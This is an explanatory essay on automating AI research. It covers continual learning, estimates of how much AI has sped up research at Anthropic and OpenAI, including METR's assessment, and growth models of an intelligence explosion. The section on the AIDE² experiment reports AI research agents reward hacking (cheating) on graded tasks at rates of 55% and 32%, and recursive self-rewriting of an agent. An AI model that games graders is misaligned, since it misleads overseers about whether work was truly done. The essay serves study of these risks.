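Whether automated research can come first and then produce continual learning may depend on how well researchers can measure learning. They can already measure it over short periods, using Continual Learning Bench or Patel's test with a new video game. But seeing how good an editor a model becomes after six months on the job takes the full six months. An automated researcher could run many trials in parallel, but it could finish only two rounds a year, each building on the last, unless it found a faster test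 that predicted the result. Automated research would therefore probably improve how much models learn in a day or a week well before it produced the colleague Patel wants.

### Sutskever's superintelligent fifteen-year-old

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, considers learning more important. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". They do very well on hard tests, yet a model may fix one bug by introducing a second, then fix the second by bringing back the first.

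Sutskever compares today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and is likely to have the better career. Evolution might explain why people learn to see or walk so easily, but mathematics and programming are too recent for it to have prepared people specifically for them. Sutskever concludes that people have a better way of learning. He thinks part of it is an internal sense of how well things are going, which is how a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each turn of the wheel.

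Sutskever therefore pictures superintelligence as a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows little but is eager to learn any job. He points out that humans can't do every job at first either, and "rely on continual learning." The company would release the system before it had finished learning, and the system would learn to be a programmer or a doctor through trial and error at work.

Patel asked what would happen if such a system learned to do machine-learning research as well as Sutskever. It could then improve its own method of learning. Alternatively, its copies could learn every job in the economy and pool what they knew, which might amount to superintelligence without any automated research. Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible, but said it was hard to predict how rapid.

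Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed take a similar position in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and has to keep updating that approximation. On that view, a model with fixed weights will always fall behind the world.

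Sutskever's argument gives good reason to think that a human-like learner could do AI research, since humans learned to do it that way, but it doesn't rule out other ways. His over-practised student does win programming competitions, and AI companies can afford to give a model far more than 10,000 hours of practice in a field as valuable to them as AI research. Progress in mathematics during 2026 suggests that this expensive approach can achieve a lot.

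In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt roughly calculated how capable an AI would be if it truly learned like a human. He estimated that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10²³ operations and expected AI training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon. One such run would use more computation than 3,000 human lifetimes. If an AI learned as much per operation as a person does, it should become vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt doubts that AI will learn this efficiently when research is first automated, which is one of his reasons for expecting automation to come before truly human-like learning.

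### A researcher who forgets every night

According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, current models are in a similar position to a brilliant researcher who joins an AI company in January knowing all the research published up to that day. She keeps perfect notes, but every morning she wakes with no memory of anything since she joined.

She could still do some of her work almost as well. To find the training settings that gave the lowest loss on a small model, she could read yesterday's table of results and try the next setting. She could also repair broken code or check whether a published result held up. Much of AI research consists of tasks like these, and a thousand copies of her could divide them up using one set of notes.

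Long projects would be harder to automate without continual learning. A researcher who forgot each day's work overnight would have to rely on her notes. If rereading each day's notes took two minutes, then after 120 working days she would spend four hours every morning catching up. An AI reads much faster, but its notes would eventually outgrow its context window. The researcher could write summaries, but if they left out the reason for an odd setting in the code, she might change the setting and bring back a fault that had taken her a week to find.

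The forgetful researcher's judgement would suffer most. An experienced researcher who has watched hundreds of training runs may suspect from the first hours of a new one that it will fail. The forgetful researcher could write down "runs like this usually fail" and attach fifty examples, but like the saxophone student, she would have instructions without practice. The effect on her ability to propose a new direction is less clear. She might have a good idea in an afternoon using what she already knew in January, or she might need months of growing dissatisfaction with the old approach.

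Every few months, an AI company can train a new model on the previous model's research notebooks, including the failed runs and how they ended. The new model may then acquire some of the judgement that the old one could only describe, and would lack experience only from the months since its training. If people plan this training, it doesn't count as continual learning under premise 1, but it could replace much of what continual learning would contribute to research.

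Continual learning would speed up the automation of AI research, because a system would less often have to reread earlier material, would remember the reasons behind decisions and would build judgement between releases. The case that it is necessary is weak for research with a measurable target and unsettled for choosing new goals, where the problem may not be a lack of memory. Existing forms of continual learning are also not sufficient. Cursor's agent, for example, learns from its users but is still a coding assistant. A system that learned as well as a person might well be able to take over the research, but nobody has built one, and the first may be developed through automated research.

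## How much of AI research is automated

Chan and colleagues report that by May 2026, AI systems were writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Both statements can be true because coding is only part of AI research, and people still do much of the rest.

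### The work in one research project

Suppose a team suspects that a model would learn more if it read the hardest text at the end of pretraining. Someone has to decide whether the idea is worth testing. A researcher then defines what counts as hard and designs an experiment, perhaps with twenty small models, half of them trained on text in the usual order. An engineer writes the code, and someone watches the runs, since a chip may fail or the loss may suddenly jump. When the runs finish, the team has to judge whether a slightly lower loss came from the new order or from luck. Finally, the company decides whether to use the method in a full-size training run, which can take three months or more.

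Epoch AI's taxonomy divides AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses it to sort the text that the company's researchers' coding agents produced. Every category grew between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January, and technical help and run monitoring grew notably after that. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the text in August, and OpenAI wrote that people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide what to scale.

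However, the volume of text is a poor measure of its importance, since a one-paragraph decision to scale up a method may commit months of compute.

### Amdahl's law

A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that was sped up, and s is how many times faster that part has become. If 80% of the work becomes ten times faster, the whole becomes 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6 times faster. A project that took 100 days would take 28, including 20 for the part that AI did not speed up. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days. Similarly, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

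The 80% in this example is a share of time, so companies' other percentages can't be used directly in the formula. The share of code that AI writes is measured in lines, which may include many easy ones that a person still has to review. The share of tasks that AI completes depends on which tasks people choose to give it. The speed of progress is how fast the company's models improve, which also depends on compute and good ideas.

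Amdahl's law also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. The extra experiments are valuable, but probably less so than the ones people already thought were worth two days of work.

### From eight times the code to less than twice the speed

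Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company added that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026) tried to work out the true gain. Thomas Kwa works at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier AI models, and the analysis is Kwa's own rather than METR's. It uses a standard economic model in which code and other work together produce research:

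researcher output = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

M is the increase in code, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa puts at half. The formula assumes AI helps only with code.

The answer hardly changes however well code substitutes for other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers would have moved time away from coding, so AI must have made coding about 23 times faster for them to produce eight times as much code. The time this freed would still raise their overall output 2.75-fold. If it substitutes very well, they would now code almost all day at only 4.2 times the old speed, and their overall output would rise about threefold.

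Research also needs compute, which AI coding agents don't supply. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's rough formula, in which research speed rises with labour to the power 0.55. By this formula, a 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output makes research about 1.8 times as fast on the same compute. Doubling the speed would take a gain of about 3.5-fold.

The weakest assumption is that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI inflates Anthropic's line count by a factor in the middle of that range, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and researchers' output only about doubles. Some of the code is also barely useful, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa's final estimate is that output rises by a factor of about 2.5. But if AI made the rest of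 the job even 1.3 times as productive, the original estimate would rise to 3.2.

### Asking the researchers

In March 2026, Anthropic also asked its staff how much AI had increased their output, and the median answer was fourfold. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, interprets this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* as a claim that AI helps as much as if employees did everything, including meetings and thinking, at four times their normal speed. It considers a gain that large very unlikely. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

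People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their own work. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Few developers would be slower with today's models, but the error shows that feeling faster is weak evidence of being faster. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

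Controlled trials would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. In a later METR study, researchers decided which of each developer's tasks could involve AI. One developer told METR (2026) that they left out tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. If many developers do this, the trial misses the tasks AI helps with most and underestimates the gain.

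### OpenAI's and Anthropic's task counts

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By then, its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. In mid-August, the median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile over $7,000.

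OpenAI also estimated how often the agents succeed at tasks, grouped by how long each task would take a person. Success rates generally rose in several of these groups between January and July. Over the year, researchers handed over more of their longer and higher-level tasks to the agents.

These success rates cover only work that researchers handed to agents, so they don't measure AI's share of OpenAI's research. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and left out uncertain ones. People also intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded in the previous six months.

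Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task takes three hours by hand, and that a researcher spends half an hour explaining it to an agent and checking the result. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task alone. At a success rate of 25%, the average time is 0.5 + 0.75 × 3, or 2.75 hours, so using the agent saves only 15 minutes. The average falls to 2 hours at 50% and 1.1 hours at 80%. Doubling the success rate from 25% to 50% cuts the researcher's time by about a quarter. Real savings could be larger, because a failed attempt may still be useful and the researcher can do other work while the agent runs.

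Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed autonomously, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI's share of the code is far higher because it includes code written by agents that engineers direct closely and whose every change they review. If the 26% took no human time and the rest went at its old pace, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. AI also helps with the other 74%, so the true gain should be larger. But some of the 26% may be work that nobody would have bothered to do before.

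Anthropic's strongest results come from tasks that a computer can score. In one internal test, each new model tries to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's research as a whole didn't speed up by the same factor, because researchers spend most of their day on things other than waiting for this code to run.

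### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside attempt to measure the speed of progress itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did it. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data. METR didn't ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

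The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of successive Anthropic models rose before and after October 2025. Including unreleased models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. It also makes it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. As Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), someone who saw only the public models could argue this.

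| METR's estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from different assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. For example, going from 80% to 90% on a test may take a small improvement if the remaining questions are like the others, or a large one if they are much harder. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the fit doesn't show which is right. Benchmarks also become less informative as models approach perfect scores. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn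 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

METR says the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later increase look larger than it was. METR's judgement that the pace had roughly doubled therefore rests partly on evidence outside the index, some of which it could not publish.

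### How much of the increase comes from AI

A company can also speed up by buying more chips or hiring better researchers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic employee said hiring was probably the biggest. But METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, AI's share of the increase would be enough on its own to make progress about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa got the same result from the code figures, although he was describing the spring and used a model with several debatable inputs.

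The 80% figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. They rated the effect on their own work more highly, saying in informal polls on the company's chat system that Anthropic's best internal model made them about twelve times as fast on average. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that a number that large might be about right. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She notes that models improve through both better algorithms and more training compute. If the two had contributed equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra allows for a factor of two or three. Finding better algorithms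 takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these matter about equally, labour must increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because the easiest discoveries are made first, keeping up the faster pace for months needs still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as before.

Cotra estimates that it takes a tenfold gain in labour to roughly double the speed of progress, while Kwa's formula gives the same doubling from a 3.5-fold gain. Kwa calculates the speed of research and development directly from researchers' output, without Cotra's separate steps for training compute and for ideas getting harder to find. Those steps account for most of the disagreement, and nobody has measured the quantities involved well enough to choose between the two estimates. Cotra's figure of ten is close to the staff's twelve, but this is weak support because people easily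 overestimate such gains.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information. METR could state its broadest conclusions and reveal where redactions mattered, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra says it also includes METR's reasons for crediting most of the current acceleration to AI.

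Outsiders can therefore check only the weaker part of the case. The published scores are compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, and outsiders have to trust METR for a narrower estimate. They have reasons to, since METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and disclosed awkward facts. It reported that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It also reported that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divides compute between safety and capabilities. Still, METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could reduce that access in future.

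The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the gain below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

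### Experiments on whole research problems

Company data cover people and AI working together. Experiments in which AI works alone have given less impressive results. In Epoch AI's October 2026 test, described in the previous section, neither model came close to matching a training method that people had invented. This fits Anthropic's statement in April, quoted by Kwa, that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement.

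Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a better result for autonomous research in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Their system, AIDE², rewrites the code around an agent's language model. This code determines how the agent searches for solutions, what it remembers and how it checks its work. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve programs on a set of AI research tasks within a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent proposes a change to the first agent's code. The system keeps the change only if the new version scores higher on average on data the inner agent never saw.

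Over eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the human-built agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the run. On a separate set of tasks, the rate of cheating (reward hacking) fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-built agent.

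Two features of the experiment limit what it proves about recursive self-improvement. Srikanth and colleagues started with a stripped-down version of an existing agent, so about three-fifths of the gain only brought it level with what engineers had already built. The language models and the agent that proposed the changes also stayed the same throughout the main run. When they had one of the improved agents propose changes instead, it continued to find improvements, but the results were too noisy to show that it was better at finding them than the human-built agent. The experiment shows AI improving a research tool several times in a row, but not that each improvement made the next one easier.

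### Why well-specified tasks come first

AIDE² could try and discard 92 proposals because a program graded each one. An agent working on an open-ended question has to judge for itself whether a result answers the question, and if it judges wrongly, it may build weeks of work on the mistake before a person notices. Developers can also use automatic grades in training, which helps models improve fastest on the kinds of tasks that have them. Measurements of progress come mostly from these tasks, so Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found in several capability measures may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

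A measurable target isn't always enough, since the models in Epoch AI's October test had one and still fell far short. One possible reason is that trying many small changes works well when each useful change raises the score a little, as the seven accepted rewrites in AIDE² did. A new training method may instead require several changes that help only when combined.

People often do the difficult part of research before a task is well specified. In the project on the order of training text, an agent could probably train the twenty models and report their losses. But someone had already guessed that order might matter, chosen what counted as hard text and decided that small models would be a fair test. If that guess was poor, the result is useless even if an agent runs the experiment ten times faster.

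AI systems have shown some judgement, however. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems, in some situations, predicted better than human experts which research ideas would work and which next steps were worth taking. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life".

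Under Amdahl's formula, progress on judgement would speed up research more than further gains in coding speed. If AI handled 80% of the work, making that part a hundred times faster instead of ten would raise the overall speed-up from 3.6 times to 4.8 times. If AI stayed ten times faster but handled 95% of the work, the overall speed-up would be 6.9 times.

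## When automated research would sustain its own acceleration

METR judged that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The pace could then fall, hold steady or keep rising. Economists and philosophers study which will happen with a small growth model, in which the outcome depends on whether better AI adds research labour faster than new discoveries get harder to make.

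### A jump, a faster pace and an acceleration

Suppose an AI company that hires at a steady rate gives its researchers a tool that doubles their output, and the tool never improves. Progress speeds up at first, but the researchers also use up the easier discoveries sooner, so the pace drifts back to what it was. After this one-off speed-up, the company stays ahead of where it would have been without the tool, but its lead stops growing.

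AI could permanently speed up research without causing it to keep accelerating. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) gives the example of AI making research ten times as fast. Each year would then bring as much progress as a decade of research at human speed, which Ord thinks could be dangerous even if the pace never rose again.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems are enough to keep AI progress speeding up without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They point out that full automation need not lead to such an acceleration, although Good assumed it would.

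### The growth model

Most analyses start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of a company's AI software. If A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that converts labour into progress.

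The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for the progress lost when researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, rather than 2.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

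If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about a quarter. Human research has generally followed this pattern. Chan and colleagues note that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Labour then equals the compute that runs the AI researchers, C, multiplied by the efficiency of their software:

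L = C × A

Putting this into the previous equation gives:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With compute fixed, only the last term can change. Improving the software adds researchers, which raises the growth rate through λ, but it also uses up easy discoveries, which lowers it through β. As A rises, the growth rate increases if λ is larger than β, stays constant if the two are equal, and falls if λ is smaller.

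Researchers usually express this as a single number, the returns to research effort:

r = λ/β

Here r always means λ/β, and fully automated progress accelerates when r is above 1. Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which is the exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt. Both quantities exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so the threshold for acceleration is the same.

The table shows what happens for three values of β if the first doubling of A after full automation takes one year and λ is 0.6.

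| | β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.8 (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Second doubling | 0.87 years | 1 year | 1.15 years |
| Eleventh doubling | 0.25 years | 1 year | 4 years |
| Total time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |

When β is 0.4, λ − β is 0.2, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. The next doubling therefore takes about 13% less time. The doubling times shrink so steadily that even infinitely many of them add up to a finite total:

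1 + 0.871 + 0.871² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.871) ≈ 7.7 years

At that point the model diverges, meaning A passes every finite level before that date. When β is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before, so progress keeps slowing but never stops, even though AI does all the work and there is no outside obstacle.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes a real quantity would reach infinity. People who use the model generally expect some limit it omits to prevent that. They think the model could still describe a long period of growth before that limit applies, much as an exponential curve describes the early growth of a population that will eventually run out of food.

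The model also differs from what most people mean by an intelligence explosion. Because A measures efficiency, the model describes a growing number of equally good AI researchers. Ord suggests calling the result a "labour explosion".

### How researchers estimate r

Nobody can measure r directly yet, because no company has handed all its research to AI. Researchers estimate it from history, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If software has improved at a steady rate, the growth in effort must have just offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In the model, that means λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so:

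r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

For example, if effort doubled every year while efficiency quadrupled, efficiency would double twice for each doubling of effort, and r would be 2.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives such estimates for three areas of AI, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90% interval is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) include values at which automated research would slow down.

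Another estimate uses OpenAI's spending and staff between 2022 and 2025. The company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Compute made up roughly two-thirds of the research budget, and weighting the two growth rates by their budget shares gives growth in research effort of about 3.2-fold a year. Training efficiency roughly tripled each year. These figures put r at about 0.96, just below the threshold.

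Neither method counts research effort well. A count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which drew heavily on computer vision research. OpenAI's figures leave out the academic research the company builds on. Ho and Whitfill think academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would raise r.

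The estimate could also be too high. Chan and colleagues point out that efficiency and compute grew together, and that some software improvements, such as the transformer, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Part of the progress credited to better software may therefore have depended on growing compute, in which case r would be lower if compute stopped growing. Ho and Whitfill add that if experiments need compute as well as labour, fixed compute could cut their estimates by a factor of three, which would put the central ones below 1.

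The separate values of λ and β are less reliable than their ratio. Across the three areas, the average λ is 1.40, which would mean doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by about 2.6. Ho and Whitfill call a λ above 1 unrealistic, since extra researchers should get in each other's way to some extent. They hope the errors in λ and β largely cancel out in the ratio.

Even a perfect estimate of r from past data might not apply to millions of AI researchers. Jones designed the model for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year. With infinitely many researchers, the model would predict infinite progress immediately, but Ho and Whitfill point out that this couldn't happen, however brilliant the researchers were. They would have to wait for their experiments to finish. The estimates are good evidence that r could be above 1, but they are too uncertain to show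 that it is.

### A tenfold pace within a year and a half

Chan and colleagues used the paper-based estimates to project how quickly fully automated research would accelerate. They averaged the estimates for the three areas, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality makes growth about 1.31 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

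At that rate, it takes about 8.5 doublings to make progress ten times as fast. For the length of the first doubling, they used 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. They rounded up to nine doublings and added up the times:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After about a year and a half, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks, and software would be more than 500 times as efficient as at the start.

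The projected period starts when AI can do all the research. Chan and colleagues assume that r stays at its estimated level throughout and that nothing else, such as a shortage of compute or data, slows progress. They note that r must eventually fall below 1 because there are physical limits to how efficient computation can become, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

The equations also require a model trained with twice the effective compute to be worth twice as many researchers. This condition is needed because the historical estimates measure training efficiency, or how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level. Better training efficiency gives a company more capable models, but not necessarily more copies of them. Chan and colleagues describe the assumption as potentially questionable. It could also be too cautious, because one brilliant researcher may achieve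 things that any number of mediocre ones could not.

The result also depends heavily on λ, whose value is uncertain. The ratio r determines whether growth accelerates, but the difference between λ and β determines how much each doubling adds. If r stayed at about 1.39, research would take about 23 months to reach the tenfold pace with a λ of 1, and about three years with a λ of 0.6. The acceleration would still be very fast by ordinary standards, but a government would have about a year longer to respond.

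On the other hand, the projection starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump as AI takes over the work. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person a day. If expert-level AI needed no more compute to run than today's systems, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers (with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million). Leading companies employ thousands. In the growth model, a thousandfold increase in labour would speed up progress about 60-fold even with a λ of 0.6, but the model is least reliable for jumps that large.

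### Generation time

In the equations so far, every software improvement adds to the research workforce instantly. In practice, a company has to find the improvement, build it into a system, test it and put it to work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and argues that it largely determines how explosive the growth can be.

Nuclear reactors show why the time each cycle takes matters. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares the returns from reinvesting intelligence with a reactor's multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. When the factor is above 1, the reaction grows by itself. In the first artificial reactor, at the University of Chicago in December 1942, the factor was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a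 delay. If all the neutrons had emerged immediately, the same factor would have doubled their number every tenth of a second.

Ord's model of AI research moves in steps. Generation n takes a time Tₙ and raises capability by some finite amount. Ord proves that capability diverges at a finite date only if two conditions both hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit in before that date.
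- The gains from those generations add up without limit.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a case in 1985 that meets both conditions. In Solomonoff's example, AI researchers run on the computers that they are improving. Whenever computers double in speed, the researchers also think twice as fast, so they need only half as long to achieve the next doubling. If the first takes two years, the total is:

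2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, and computing speed diverges at the end of them.

Now suppose that no generation can take less than three months, because people or machines have to make and install the new chips. The first four doublings take 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years as before, so computers are 16 times as fast after three years and nine months. Every later doubling also takes three months. Speed then grows 16-fold every year, which is very fast but still exponential, so it does not become infinite in a finite time.

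The same reasoning applies to any minimum generation time. If each generation takes at least three months, at most 40 fit into ten years. Each adds a finite amount, so the total after ten years is finite, however large each gain is.

Growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose each generation takes six months and adds the square of A to A. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after two and a half years. A eventually overtakes every exponential curve but is finite on every date. If the same rule operated continuously instead of in generations, A would diverge after six months. Ord therefore thinks that the standard growth model makes divergence look easier than it is.

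Generation times can also keep shrinking without producing divergence. If the generations took 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year, ¼ of a year and so on, the total time would grow without limit. Divergence requires the times to shrink fast enough that their sum is finite.

In AI, generation times range from seconds to decades. An agent can rewrite the software around its own model in seconds, but a better pretraining method takes months to yield benefits, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology might take decades. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes.

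The distinction also matters for Chan and colleagues' projection. By the ninth doubling, software quality doubles in about two weeks, but a frontier training run can take three months or more. A company can use some improvements without a new training run, such as code that lets the existing model use fewer chips. Improvements that require a newly trained model would contribute to research much later than the equations imply, unless training runs became far shorter.

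Ord thinks a plausible explosion would go through several phases. Progress would be exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI took over more of the work, generation times would fall and the growth rate would climb in a self-sustaining acceleration. Once generation times stopped falling, growth would be exponential again, but at a much faster rate. Finally, progress would level off as the technology approached its limits.

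*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds a similar limit using a reproduction number like the one for a disease. The number compares how much an improvement in AI boosts later research with how much harder the next improvement has become. When it is above 1, a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next. But if the number were 1.5 and a cycle took six months, the gain could grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, or 2.25-fold a year, no matter how many researchers or chips the company added.

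More researchers and chips can speed up progress without changing Burtsev's reproduction number. A company can improve its models very quickly while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. This makes METR's doubling hard to interpret. To know whether it will sustain itself, researchers would have to measure the feedback over several development cycles and how quickly discoveries are getting harder to make. Burtsev also shows that if AI companies learn enough from each other's advances, the industry as a whole can pass the threshold even when no single company has.

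### The threshold while people still do part of the work

Acceleration could start before research is fully automated, so Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also applies while people still do some of the research. Progress accelerates by itself when a 1% improvement in software raises the speed of further progress, dA/dt, by more than 1%.

Two effects determine that percentage. Earlier discoveries directly contribute 1 − β in the standard model, and more capable AI contributes by helping with research. When AI does all the research, this second contribution is λ, so the condition is again λ > β. The second contribution is usually smaller when people still do part of the work, but it only has to exceed β.

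Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough calculation using the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that METR also used. Historically, software efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. A tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to the index. To keep the process going, that seven-point gain would have to make AI research about three times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

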